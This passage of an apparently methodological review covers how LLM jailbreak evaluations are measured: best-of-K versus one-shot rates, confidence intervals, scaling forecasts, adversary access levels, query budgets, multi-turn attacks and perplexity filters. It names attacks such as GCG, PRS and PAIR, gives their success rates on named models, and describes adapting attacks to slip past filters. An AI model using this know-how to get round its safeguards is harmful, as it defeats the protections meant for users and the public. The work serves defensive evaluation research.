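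The two figures use different aggregation rules. For each request, GCG ran for 500 steps, and the test used one response to the final string. Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 in all. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a separate judge evaluated it. Chouldechova and colleagues found that applying the judge to every response instead raised the rate only modestly, so they treat Generation Exploitation's 89 per cent as roughly a best-of-392 rate and GCG's 31 per cent as a one-shot rate.

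A request that succeeds once in a hundred tries on average has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. A fairer test would have taken 392 of the 500 strings GCG produced during its search and counted a goal as achieved if any of them worked. Generation Exploitation might still have had the higher success rate, but we can't tell from the published figures.

To separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the attack with 49 responses per request under every setting. As temperature (the main control on randomness) increased, the 13B model's best-of-49 rate rose steadily, but its one-shot rate stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures. More randomness had lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it slightly above zero for others, which moved the system from something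 like the bottom row of the table of populations towards the top row. The smaller 7B model's one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature, so there the settings probably had some effect of their own.

### Asking again as a baseline

Repetition alone can produce high success rates, so a jailbreak has to beat repetition before its design can be credited. Chouldechova and colleagues took the 160 requests used by Chu and colleagues, unaltered, and sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2 at a temperature of 2.0. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had reached 88 per cent, plus or minus 4 points, also with about 50 attempts. Most of the others had stayed below 60 per cent on Llama 2.

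This does not show that the best jailbreak was worthless. The judges differed, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect them largely to agree. The paper's main text gives the model for this run as 7B, but the set-up appendix gives it as 13B. The requests included harmless ones that the model would answer anyway. A temperature of 2.0 is far above ordinary settings, and many commercial services do not let users choose it. Models produce more incoherent text at high temperatures, and judges sometimes mistake that text for compliance.

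The result is still a serious problem for papers that compare a best-of-50 jailbreak with a single unaltered request. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 answers per unaltered request and stricter judging, and found a lower rate that supports the same conclusion. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that any paper reporting a best-of-*K* rate show that its attack beats *K* samples of the unaltered request, and they suggest random changes to the request as a tougher baseline.

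Readers can rarely make this correction themselves, because papers often don't explain clearly how their rates were calculated and omit the calculation from the published code. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logged data were too coarse to reanalyse. A file with the verdict on every attempt at every goal would let others compute whichever rate they need.

### Sampling error

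Even a coherent and valid comparison rests on a limited number of goals. If a tester draws *n* goals at random from 𝒟 and observes a rate *A*, an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

$$A \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}.$$

For a rate of 40 per cent on 50 goals, the formula gives a margin of about 14 percentage points either way, a range of roughly 26 to 54 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many goals. The formula also assumes a random draw, but most test sets are lists that somebody wrote or selected, so the real uncertainty about 𝒟 is usually larger.

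The approximation is unreliable near 0 and 100 per cent. If no attack succeeds on any of 50 goals, it gives a margin of zero. The exact Clopper-Pearson method, one of several that Kazdan and colleagues mention, gives an upper limit of about 7 per cent, so the system could still fail on one goal in 15.

Making more attempts at each goal is not a substitute for testing more goals. Suppose an attack is tried 50 times on each of 50 goals, and its average one-shot success rate is 10 per cent. If every goal has *p* = 0.1, the 2,500 results are effectively independent and the margin of error is about 1.2 points. If the attack always succeeds on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest, each goal gives the same result 50 times and the margin is about 8 points, the same as with one attempt per goal. In the second case, an interval that treats all 2,500 responses as independent would be about seven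 times too narrow.

Comparing two attacks on the same goals can be more informative than their separate intervals suggest. Suppose attack A achieves 25 of 50 goals and attack B achieves 18. According to a test that ignores the pairing, equally good attacks would show a gap at least this large about 16 per cent of the time. McNemar's test uses only the goals on which the attacks disagree. If the attacks are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one.

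| | Both succeed | Only A | Only B | Neither | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar strengths | 17 | 8 | 1 | 24 | 4% |
| Different strengths | 10 | 15 | 8 | 17 | 21% |

The totals are 25 and 18 in both rows. A split of 8 to 1 is fairly good evidence that A is better, while a split of 15 to 8 could easily be luck. Readers who have only the two percentages cannot tell which split produced them.

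Statistical significance does not make a comparison fair. With enough requests, Huang and colleagues could have shown beyond doubt that a best-of-392 success rate exceeded a one-shot rate, but that would not have shown which attack was better.

### Predicting many attempts from a few

Real attackers can automate thousands of attempts, but testing every goal thousands of times is expensive. The standard estimator, borrowed from research on code generation, needs at least *K* attempts per goal. If *b* attempts at a goal gave *c* successes, it is

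$$1 - \binom{b-c}{K} \Big/ \binom{b}{K},$$

the share of all possible groups of *K* attempts that contain at least one success. With two successes in ten attempts, the best-of-5 estimate is 78 per cent. Putting the observed rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K* gives only 67 per cent, because that shortcut is biased downwards.

The shortcut's errors are worst for hard goals. If a goal's true *p* is 0.003, there is a 74 per cent chance that 100 attempts will all fail, and the shortcut then gives a risk of zero for any budget. Yet 1,000 attempts would achieve the goal at least once 95 per cent of the time.

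Feng and colleagues deal with this by estimating how *p* varies across goals. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit the curve to the number of successes on each goal. One parameter, called *a* here, is larger when very hard goals are scarcer. For large budgets, the share of goals not yet achieved shrinks in proportion to *K*^(−*a*). If 30 per cent of goals remain unachieved after 100 attempts and *a* is 0.4, about 30 × (100/1000)^0.4, or 12 per cent, should remain after 1,000.

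Feng and colleagues tested the method on three attacks, two models and two judges, using 100 attempts per goal to predict the best-of-1,000 rate. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the shortcut. The largest error was a 6-point underestimate for random letter changes on GPT-4.1-mini. These errors mostly measure extrapolation to a higher budget on the same 159 requests. When they fitted the curve on only 40 of the requests, the average error rose to 2.9 points. Their proposed confidence interval reflects uncertainty about *a* but treats the measured best-of-100 rate as exact, so it is too narrow for claims about 𝒟 as a whole.

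Kazdan and colleagues fit the same kind of curve but spend more attempts on the goals that have yielded the fewest successes, since the easy ones add little information about large budgets. They also criticise the common practice of extrapolating from a straight line drawn through the rates at small *K* on a logarithmic scale. Those rates all come from the same responses, so they are not independent, and the line sometimes gives success rates above 100 per cent.

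Researchers disagree about what happens at large *k*, where the result depends on the hardest goals. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) writes the best-of-*k* rate as 1 − E[*P*^*k*], where *P* is the chance of a safe response. If *P* never exceeds some ceiling below 1, such as 0.99, the share of goals for which all *k* attempts fail falls at least as fast as 0.99^*k*, which is exponential. If *P* is arbitrarily close to 1 for some goals, the decline can be much slower.

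Biroli argues that a finite test set can create the exponential pattern by itself, because any list of requests has a hardest one. He also rejects the fixed power *K*^(−*a*) and fits a curve whose decline gradually steepens. He extrapolated this curve from 100 altered requests to 10,000 on five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the tests added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a customer of a commercial chatbot cannot do. A tenfold extrapolation like that of Feng and colleagues has reasonable support, but a forecast for a million attempts depends heavily on the assumed curve.

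### When a rate is the wrong object

A company that serves millions of people may care less about the share of goals an attacker can achieve than about whether any dangerous answer gets out. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the aggregate risk over *n* queries as

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i),$$

where *p*ᵢ is the chance that query *i* produces the harmful behaviour. If each of a million queries carries a one-in-a-million chance, the aggregate risk is 63 per cent, although an ordinary test of a few hundred requests would almost certainly record a rate of zero.

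Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast such risks by measuring *p* for each query in a small test and extrapolating from the ten highest values. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. They tested Claude models from 2024 with attackers who did not adapt, and mostly used the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword as a proxy for harm. Even with this wide margin of error, a forecast may still distinguish a failure that a company should expect every day from one it may never see.

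Sometimes the tester does not need a probability. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) when its purpose is an "existence proof". A tester who gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's records has found a flaw that the company must fix, whether it took one attempt or 10,000. The tester does not need a representative set of goals, but still needs a defensible success criterion, because a false alarm proves nothing. One success refutes a claim that a safeguard never fails. To refute a claim that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts, the tester also has to count the unsuccessful attempts.

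## Specifying the adversary's goal, knowledge and access

Many papers reduce the conditions 𝒞 of a threat model to one word, "white-box" or "black-box", even though several conditions vary independently. These are what the attacker wants, knows, can observe and can change, and whether they developed the attack on the target system or on another model.

### What a specification has to cover

An attacker may want an answer to one particular request, help with anything in a category such as fraud, or any harmful output at all. The same results can mean different things for each goal. Suppose a jailbreak works on 5 of 50 fraud requests. An attacker who needs an answer to one of the 50, picked at random, has a 10 per cent chance of getting it, while an attacker who only wants a screenshot that embarrasses the company can use any of the five that worked.

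When a model acts as an agent that operates other software, the description of the adversary's goal should also include where the harm occurs. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks on such agents, separates harmful final answers from unsafe behaviour in an intermediate component. An agent might run a forbidden command and then write a harmless summary, and a tester who reads only the summary would wrongly record a failed attack.

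A threat model should list the attacker's knowledge of the model separately from their knowledge of its defences. A customer may know which model a product uses without knowing that a filter screens its answers. Another attacker may have the filter's source code without knowing which model it protects.

How an attacker can search for a successful prompt depends on what they can observe. The prompt-rewriting attack PAIR needs only the text of the answers. Some services also return the probability of each token, so an attacker can tell when a new prompt makes a refusal less likely, even if the answer hasn't changed yet. With the weights, an attacker can also compute gradients, which suggest the most promising changes to the prompt. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tests one attack at each level: PAIR for text, LAA for token probabilities and AutoDAN for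 full access.

Attackers also differ in what they can change. A person using a chat window can usually write only the user's messages, while a programmer who builds on the model can often also write the system prompt and set the temperature. Other attackers may control a document the model retrieves, or the model's weights. An attacker who cannot change the decoding settings cannot use Generation Exploitation, however high its published success rate.

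The last item is where the attacker developed the attack. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) surveys 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and separates attackers who can query the target before their final attempt from those who cannot. Someone who writes malware to infect a particular company, for example, may have no way to test it on that company's detector. They can instead build a transfer attack on a substitute model, which works better the more closely the substitute resembles the target. Hybrid attacks use both a substitute and queries to the target, for example by finding a promising starting point on the substitute and refining it with queries. An attacker can have full access to one model during development but only a text box for the real attack, so the specification should describe both stages.

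### One label, several adversaries

Two recent papers on jailbreaks assume a black-box attacker but give the attacker different access. In the 2026 survey *SoK*, the attacker controls the user's input and outside content but cannot modify trusted system prompts. In *Jailbreaking Commercial Black-Box LLMs with Explicitly Harmful Prompts* (2025), the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but can write messages in both the developer and user roles. Developer messages contain standing instructions from whoever builds a product on the model. A programmer with an account can write them, but a person using the finished chatbot normally cannot. A success rate for one attacker may not apply to the other, even on the same model.

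Definitions of "white-box" vary just as much. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) lets the white-box attacker alter any parameter, fine-tune the model and read its training data. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) requires only that the attacker can see some of the model's internals. The 2026 survey counts an attacker as white-box if they have access to either the internals or information about the defence, so someone who knows only how the filter works could qualify.

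"Grey-box" is supposed to cover the cases in between, but it has at least three meanings:

- In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, the attacker sees token probabilities.
- In *DecipherGuard* (2025), the attacker has technical documentation or knows which model the system uses.
- In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the attacker may be a compromised insider with limited authority, or someone in the supply chain.

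Such differences can make comparisons unfair. Suya and colleagues found papers that gave a new attack more access than the older attacks they compared it with. In one case, when Suya and colleagues gave the older attack substitute models too, the newer paper's claim that its attack was better no longer held.

### The FAIL model

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe the same problem in research on classifiers. They cite two black-box papers, one in which the attacker knows all the features (the measured properties the classifier uses to make decisions) and another in which the attacker has only the raw data. A commercial malware detector may combine a public design with private training data and a mix of known and secret features, so neither "white-box" nor "black-box" describes an attacker who knows only its public parts.

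Their FAIL model describes the attacker along four dimensions:

- **Features:** which features the attacker knows.
- **Algorithm:** which learning algorithm the attacker uses to prepare the attack, which may differ from the real one.
- **Instances:** which labelled training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can modify.

Features and Leverage are separate because an attacker may know about a feature they cannot change. A malware author might know that the detector uses a program's reputation score but have no way to raise it.

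For each dimension, Suciu and colleagues ask whether a paper specifies the attacker's limits, answering "yes", "omitted" or "irrelevant", and whether it tests the attack along that dimension. In an earlier attack by Carlini and others, the answer for Algorithm is "yes", because the paper states that the attacker needs complete knowledge of the model, and it also tests the attack without the model's parameters. Instances are "irrelevant", because the attack never uses the victim's training data. Features are "omitted", because the paper does not discuss what the attacker knows about them. An "omitted" answer marks a hidden assumption, since the attack may depend on knowledge that the paper never mentions.

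For defences, Suciu and colleagues ask whether each dimension of the threat model serves to keep something secret or to make the attack harder. This question exposed a gap in RONI, a defence that discards training examples if they noticeably reduce the classifier's performance. RONI assumed that the attacker did not know the training set, but its evaluation did not consider attackers who knew enough about everything else. Their poisoning attack, StingRay, uses examples that each do little damage alone but together change the classifier's decision on one chosen item. StingRay got past RONI even though the attacker did not know the training set.

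FAIL does not fit chatbots directly. It treats the attacker's goals and budget as constraints outside its four dimensions, and none of those dimensions covers what the attacker sees after each query. But its distinction between what an attacker knows and what they can change applies well to prompts. For example, an attacker may have read a leaked system prompt but be unable to edit it.

### Why some adversaries cannot be ranked

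Describe an adversary *a* by three sets: the information they start with, *I*ₐ; what they can observe, *O*ₐ; and the parts of the system they can change, *W*ₐ. Adversary *b* is at least as strong as *a* if *b* has everything that *a* has:

$$a \preceq b \iff I_a \subseteq I_b,\quad O_a \subseteq O_b,\quad W_a \subseteq W_b.$$

Let α\*(*a*) be the highest success rate that adversary *a* can reach with any available attack on a given target system, with the goals, success criterion and budget held fixed. If *a* ⪯ *b*, then α\*(*a*) ≤ α\*(*b*), because *b* can run *a*'s best attack and ignore any extra powers.

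This relation is a partial order, which means that it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Take four adversaries who start with the same information:

| Adversary | Observes | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Chat user | Text | User's messages |
| Probability reader | Text and token probabilities | User's messages |
| System-prompt writer | Text | User's messages and system prompt |
| Full customer | Text and token probabilities | User's messages and system prompt |

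The chat user is the weakest adversary and the full customer is the strongest. The probability reader and the system-prompt writer can't be ranked against each other, because each can run attacks that the other cannot. The probability reader can track small changes in the chance of a refusal, while the system-prompt writer can rewrite the model's standing instructions. An experiment may show which of the two does better against one model, but the result could reverse on another.

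An adversary with a copy of an open model's weights ranks above all four if the target is the model alone. If the target is a commercial product that adds a secret filter, and the adversary cannot query that product, they no longer rank above the chat user, who can learn what the filter blocks by trial and error.

The order also shows how far a result extends. If a chat user can break a system, so can the other three. A defence that holds against the full customer also holds against the three weaker adversaries, but a defence tested only against the probability reader may fail against the system-prompt writer.

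Measured success rates do not always rise with the adversary's access, because researchers may not have found the best attack for each adversary. Suya and colleagues built the most successful attack to date for adversaries who see a classifier's scores for its top few labels. It still did worse than existing attacks for adversaries who see only the chosen label. An adversary who sees the scores can ignore them and run a label-only attack, so the lower success rate reflects a weakness in the score-based attack.

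### Threat profiles that software can read

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences based on prompts, tried to make such assumptions explicit in a form that a program can check. Their software, PromptSecurity, describes an experiment as

$$\langle M, A, D, S, J \rangle,$$

where *M* is the model, *A* the attack, *D* the defence, *S* the set of test requests and *J* the judge. The tester enters the settings for each part in a structured text file, in a format such as JSON or YAML:

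| Part | Examples of recorded settings |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, version, temperature, maximum length of answer |
| Attack | Required access, helper models, query budget |
| Defence | Point of intervention, thresholds, combination with other defences |
| Test requests | Source, identifier of each request, sampling method |
| Judge | Model, written criteria, rule for reading its verdict |

The program rejects impossible combinations, such as an attack that needs gradients paired with a commercial service that does not provide them. It also logs software versions and random seeds. Hong and colleagues treat two results as directly comparable only if both the parts and their relevant settings match.

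The 2025 version measures an attack by the number of model calls it makes while preparing a prompt, including calls to helper models. An attack that sends 20 prompts to the target therefore gets the same count as one that sends a single prompt and makes 19 calls to a helper on the attacker's own computer, although only the first gives the target's operator much chance to notice. A 2026 revision also records running time and a separate count of helper calls, but according to the revision, the main count still does not mean the same thing for every attack.

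#### What the evaluation found

The 2025 version reported only baseline results, without attacks or defences. Open models that the team ran itself generally gave more harmful answers than commercial models. The text describes the default score as the mean of five judges based on GPT models, but the printed averages also include two other judges. For Microsoft's Phi-4 on one set of requests, the five judges average 14.8 per cent and the table gives 26.0 per cent, mainly because one of the other two judges, a simple check for refusal phrases, gave a score of 88 per cent.

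The revision is much larger. Hong and colleagues tested 11 models, most of the commercial ones from 2025, with 20 attacks and nine defences. They used 100 harmful requests and ran 1,662 compatible combinations, including tests with no attack or no defence. Without a defence, the 16 black-box attacks succeeded more often on the open models than on the commercial ones. Following each request before and after the attack shows why:

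| Share of requests | Commercial models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer without an attack | 10.3% | 36.0% |
| Answer became harmful under attack | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| Answer stopped being harmful under attack | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| Harmful answer under attack | 26.5% | 36.8% |

The attacks produced new harmful answers at almost the same rate in open and commercial models. The open models gave more harmful answers mainly because they had already answered more of the requests without an attack. The attacks also stopped many of those answers, often because a small model could not understand the disguised request. Ministral 8B gave harmful answers to 55 per cent of the plain requests, but to an average of only 25 per cent after an attack rewrote them. Hong and colleagues do not attribute the difference between the groups to access, since the commercial models also differ in size and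 safety training. They chose half the requests because models often answered them and half because models rarely did, so these percentages do not estimate the rate for harmful requests in general.

On Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the best black-box attack succeeded on 97 per cent of requests, while the best attack that needs internal access succeeded on only 78 per cent. A white-box attacker has full access and can run both, so their best measured success rate is at least 97 per cent.

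Settings that papers often treat as details also had large effects. One attack, ABJ, uses a helper model to write part of the prompt. Its success rate on Qwen3 8B ranged from 27 to 61 per cent, depending on the helper. The rate was highest with Vicuna 13B, an old model that never refused to take part. When Hong and colleagues rejudged the same saved answers, one judge marked 83 to 94 per cent as harmful if given the attack prompt, and 3 to 18 per cent if given the original request.

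#### What the profiles cannot express

PromptSecurity enforces only two levels of access. It treats every commercial service as black-box, even one that returns token probabilities, and treats a local model as white-box if the program can read its internals. All four adversaries in the table of access levels would therefore be black-box. The revision defines grey-box access, but its classification still lists attacks on decoding settings under "black-box", with a note that they are really grey-box.

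The five-part description also names the defence but does not specify what the attacker knows about it. The revised software cannot run attacks that develop over a conversation with the target, and its experiments exclude lasting changes to the model.

The reliability of the entries depends on the people who fill them in. The 2025 version lists the IFSJ attack as black-box, but the revision lists it as needing white-box access. The 2025 version also lists ABJ as using no helper model, but the revision shows that the choice of helper strongly affects it. The team may have changed the software between versions, but a reader of the earlier entry would have had no reason to ask about the helper. The format is still clearly better than a one-word label because others can see and correct the entries.

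### A complete specification

A realistic study might ask how often an ordinary subscriber can get help with fraud from a commercial chatbot. The study below is invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target system | One dated model version with the company's own system prompt and filters, default temperature, no tools or web access; all tests within one week |
| Goal | A usable answer to one particular fraud request; an answer to a different request does not count |
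| Goal distribution | Requests for help with fraud that break the company's policy, represented by 200 drawn at random from a larger pool written by fraud investigators |
| Knowledge of the model | Its name and public documentation; no weights, training data or system prompt |
| Knowledge of the defence | That filters exist, and what the company has published about them; no code or thresholds |
| Observations | The text of each answer and any notice that a filter has blocked it; no token probabilities |
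| Possible changes | The user's messages only; no control of the system prompt, decoding settings, retrieved content or weights |
| Development | On the target system, with 40 other requests from the same pool and at most 2,000 queries; the method is then fixed |
| Budget | 20 attempts per request, each a new conversation with one message and one answer; calls to one named helper model counted separately |
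| Success criterion | The answer gives specific, correct help with the fraud that the user did not supply |
| Judge | A named language model that sees the original request and the answer; two investigators check a random sample of its positive and negative verdicts |
| Aggregation | A request counts as achieved if any of the 20 attempts succeeds; the study also reports the one-shot rate and publishes every verdict |
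| Baseline | The unaltered request, sent 20 times |
| Defender | Makes no changes during the test and does not suspend accounts |
| Cost of the defence | The share of 200 harmless questions about fraud prevention that the system refuses or blocks, compared with the same model without filters |

The study estimates the best-of-20 rate for a chat user, the weakest adversary in the table of access levels. If the attack achieves 80 of the 200 goals, the observed rate is 40 per cent, plus or minus about 7 percentage points of sampling error. An attacker who could also write the system prompt should do at least as well, since they could leave it unchanged and run the same attack. But a low rate for the chat user, such as 2 per cent, would not show that the rate is also low for an attacker who can write the system prompt.

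The entry on account suspension also limits the result. Real companies may close an account after repeated attempts at fraud, so a subscriber who needs 20 tries might never complete them. To measure how much suspension helps, the team has to switch it on and specify how many accounts the attacker may open.

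## Counting the adversary's resources

The hypothetical fraud study allows 20 attempts per request, but an attempt can be one typed sentence or the product of a week's work. Researchers measure an adversary's resources in at least six units, and an attack that seems to need few resources by one measure can need many by another.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Complete tries at a goal, each with its own verdict | The work behind each try and the lessons of earlier ones |
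| Queries | Calls to the target system | The length of each call, the size of the model, work on other models |
| Turns | The attacker's messages within one conversation | Conversations the attacker abandoned and restarted |
| Computation | Arithmetic operations, usually floating-point operations (FLOPs) | Human skill and the risk of detection |
| Money | Payments for services or hardware | Tools and labour the attacker already has |
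| Expert time | Hours of skilled work | Differences in skill and the computing the expert uses |

Two attacks with the same number of queries can need very different amounts of computation. By a common approximation, a model performs two FLOPs per parameter for each token it processes. A query of 100 tokens to a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOPs. A query of 10,000 tokens to a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁵, a thousand times as many.

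Counting computation alone can also mislead. GCG runs the model about 256,000 times per request, but it does so on the attacker's own hardware, where nobody is monitoring. A few hundred queries to a commercial service take far less computation but may get the attacker's account closed.

The time an expert needs to break a model is closer to what a company wants to know about a determined attacker, although it varies with the expert. Davies reports in the conference talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

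### Success against budget

A single success rate describes one budget, often the largest the researchers could afford. A curve shows the rate at every budget up to that limit. Let *C*ᵢ be what the attacker had spent when they first achieved goal *i*, or infinity if they never did. For *n* goals and a budget *b*, the curve is

$$A(b) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : C_i \le b\}.$$

Researchers can draw the whole curve from one set of runs if they log the cost of each first success.

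Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, provide the data for such a curve. Their benchmark has 21 scenarios, most of them prompt injections or attempts to extract private data. In one, the model under attack reviews conference papers, and an author's rebuttal contains forged scores. Another language model writes the attacks. It has up to 15 rounds, sees how the defending model answered in earlier rounds, and stops at its first success. Jain and colleagues tried every pairing of three models as attacker and defender, five times per scenario, which gave 945 contests. They then scored the saved contests as if each had ended earlier:

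| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

A one-round test would have found almost no successful attacks. The curves for Opus and GPT-5.4 cross between 10 and 15 rounds, so which model looks safer depends on when the test stops. The final gap is 25 successes versus 30, each out of 315 contests, which could easily be chance. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher rates after 15 rounds, from 8.3 to 19.0 per cent.

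Cutting long runs short may also underrate attackers with small budgets, because an attacker who knows they have three rounds might open more aggressively than one who has 15.

Curves also cross when only one attack needs an upfront investment. Suppose attack A costs $500 to develop and then 10 cents per request, while attack B costs $5 per request with no development, and both work equally well. With $250, an attacker can use B on 50 requests but can't afford to develop A. With $1,000, they can use B on 200 requests or A on 5,000. The curves cross at about $510. A comparison on 50 requests would favour B, although A is far more useful to someone with thousands of requests.

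Evaluations that combine attacks also need to count attempts. Jain and colleagues found that their three attacking models together produced 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone. But the three also had three times as many contests in total, so the gain does not show that using different attackers works better than giving the best one more contests.

### Turns, rounds and memory

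Each round in *Adaptive Adversaries* opens a new session, so the defender does not remember earlier rounds, but the attacker does. To measure the effect of the attacker's memory, Jain and colleagues removed it in three scenarios and kept the limit of 15 attempts. Attackers with memory succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and attackers without it succeeded in none. A budget of 15 attempts therefore does not adequately describe an adversary unless the threat model also states what the attacker carries over from one attempt to the next.

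Memory also helped the defender. With its instructions unchanged, the attacker succeeded in 17 of 54 contests when the defender could see the earlier rounds, down from 31 of 54 when it could not. Those instructions wrongly told the attacker that every session was new, which may have hurt its play. But attackers with instructions written for a continuous conversation succeeded even less often, in 8 of 54 contests.

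Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, which develop over a conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 2.2 per cent of the single prompts and 11.2 per cent of the multi-turn attacks. The corresponding rates were 2.7 and 24.7 per cent for GPT-5.4, and 18 and 73 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

Amazon's three Nova models, by contrast, had lower rates in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test, with Nova Lite's falling by 35 points. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, 7.9 per cent, although Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* describes its single-turn rate as relatively high. Opus 4.5, which had the lowest single-turn rate, had a slightly higher multi-turn rate than Nova 2 Lite. If each model faced an equal share of the attacks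 and every attack was independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 9 per cent of the time.

The number of turns alone can't explain the Nova results. An attacker allowed to hold a whole conversation can always send the single prompt and stop, so extra turns should never lower the best achievable success rate. The results probably differ because the two tests used different material. The single prompts came from a fixed set built around techniques such as paraphrase and impersonation, while the conversations followed strategies such as gradual escalation.

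Conley and Chang describe their design as comparative, not causal, and it supports their main point that a single-turn score poorly predicts multi-turn resistance. But to isolate the effect of the number of turns, they would have to give both attackers the same goals and let the multi-turn attacker also use every single-turn prompt.

Whether the model's reasoning mode was on mattered about as much as the number of turns. Grok 4.1 Fast failed on 88 per cent of multi-turn attacks with reasoning off and about 43 per cent with it on. A paper therefore needs to report the reasoning mode as well as the model name to identify its target system.

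### The N-gram perplexity threat model

In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) tried to give jailbreaks something like the 8/255 limit on image perturbations. They limited how unnatural the attacker's text may be and measured the computation each attack needs.

The attacker sends one message and gets one answer. They may know the model's weights, but they cannot remove the system prompt, change the chat template or write the start of the model's answer. The limit on the text works as follows:

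1. Count how often each token follows each other token in about a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. These pairs are bigrams, the simplest case of an N-gram, a run of *N* tokens.
2. Estimate the probability of a token *w*ₙ after the token before it as

$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})},$$

where *C* is a count. Adding one to the count of every pair keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero.

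3. Slide a window of eight tokens along the prompt. Each window contains seven pairs, and its perplexity is

$$\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

4. Reject the prompt if any window reaches 38,276, a threshold that 99.9 per cent of windows of natural text stay below.

If every pair in a window has a probability of one in a hundred, the perplexity is 100. The threshold is loose enough to allow an occasional strange pair. If six pairs have a probability of one in a thousand and the seventh has a probability of one in a billion, the perplexity is about 7,200 and the window passes. With two one-in-a-billion pairs, it rises to about 52,000 and the prompt fails.

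#### Adapting the attacks

The filter stopped almost all prompts from GCG and PRS, a program that makes random changes to a string inside a fixed template. Boreiko and colleagues then changed five attacks so that each considered only text that would pass. They tried several versions of each and reported the best. The tests used 300 harmful requests and ten open models from 2023 and 2024, with at most 13 billion parameters, so the rates are now historical:

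| Attack | Average ASR, original attack without the filter | Average ASR, adapted attack with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST were designed to produce readable text, yet PRS beat them even under a rule that should favour them. Boreiko and colleagues conclude that search programs such as PRS and GCG outperform attacks that use a language model to write prompts. PRS came first on all ten models, which is strong evidence for its part of that claim. The evidence for GCG's second place is much weaker, because at least one of the readable attacks beat it on four models.

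Boreiko and colleagues include computation in their threat model, but their formal definition of a jailbreak limits only perplexity. They plot each attack's success rate against FLOPs and generally let each attack stop by its own rule. The success rates in their table therefore come from unequal amounts of computation, and attacks can be compared at equal computation only on the curves. They had to replace BEAST's original rule, which stopped the search after one minute, because how much computation fits in a minute depends on the hardware.

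### Does an attacker need fluent text?

A criminal doesn't need to write fluent prompts. If a string of gibberish gets a chatbot to explain a weapon, the explanation is just as useful as one obtained with a fluent prompt.

Boreiko and colleagues justify the limit by noting that perplexity filters are an established defence and that NVIDIA recommends one for production use, so attackers may have to satisfy such a limit in practice. This is a good argument when the target has such a filter, but the filter then belongs in the description of the target system. For a product without one, the limit excludes attacks that would work.

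The result depends heavily on the filter's threshold. With a threshold that only 95 per cent of natural windows pass, PRS succeeded about 25 per cent of the time on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 62 per cent under the original threshold. A company would choose a threshold by how many ordinary messages it is willing to reject, not by any fact about attackers. Long messages are more likely to be rejected because they contain many windows, each of which could trigger the filter.

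In the other test, Boreiko and colleagues translated the 300 requests into other languages. The filter rejected 69 per cent of them in Finnish, 38 per cent in French and 29 per cent in German, but 1 per cent in Russian and none in Chinese. The counts come from a collection that is officially English-only, so for an attacker who writes in Finnish, the limit measures how closely the text resembles that collection rather than how fluent it is.

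The limit is still useful for ranking attacks on English requests, because it is precise, takes little compute to check and is the same for every model. Adapted PRS lost only seven points on average under it, so a reader who rejects the fluency rule would still choose the same attack as the strongest.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

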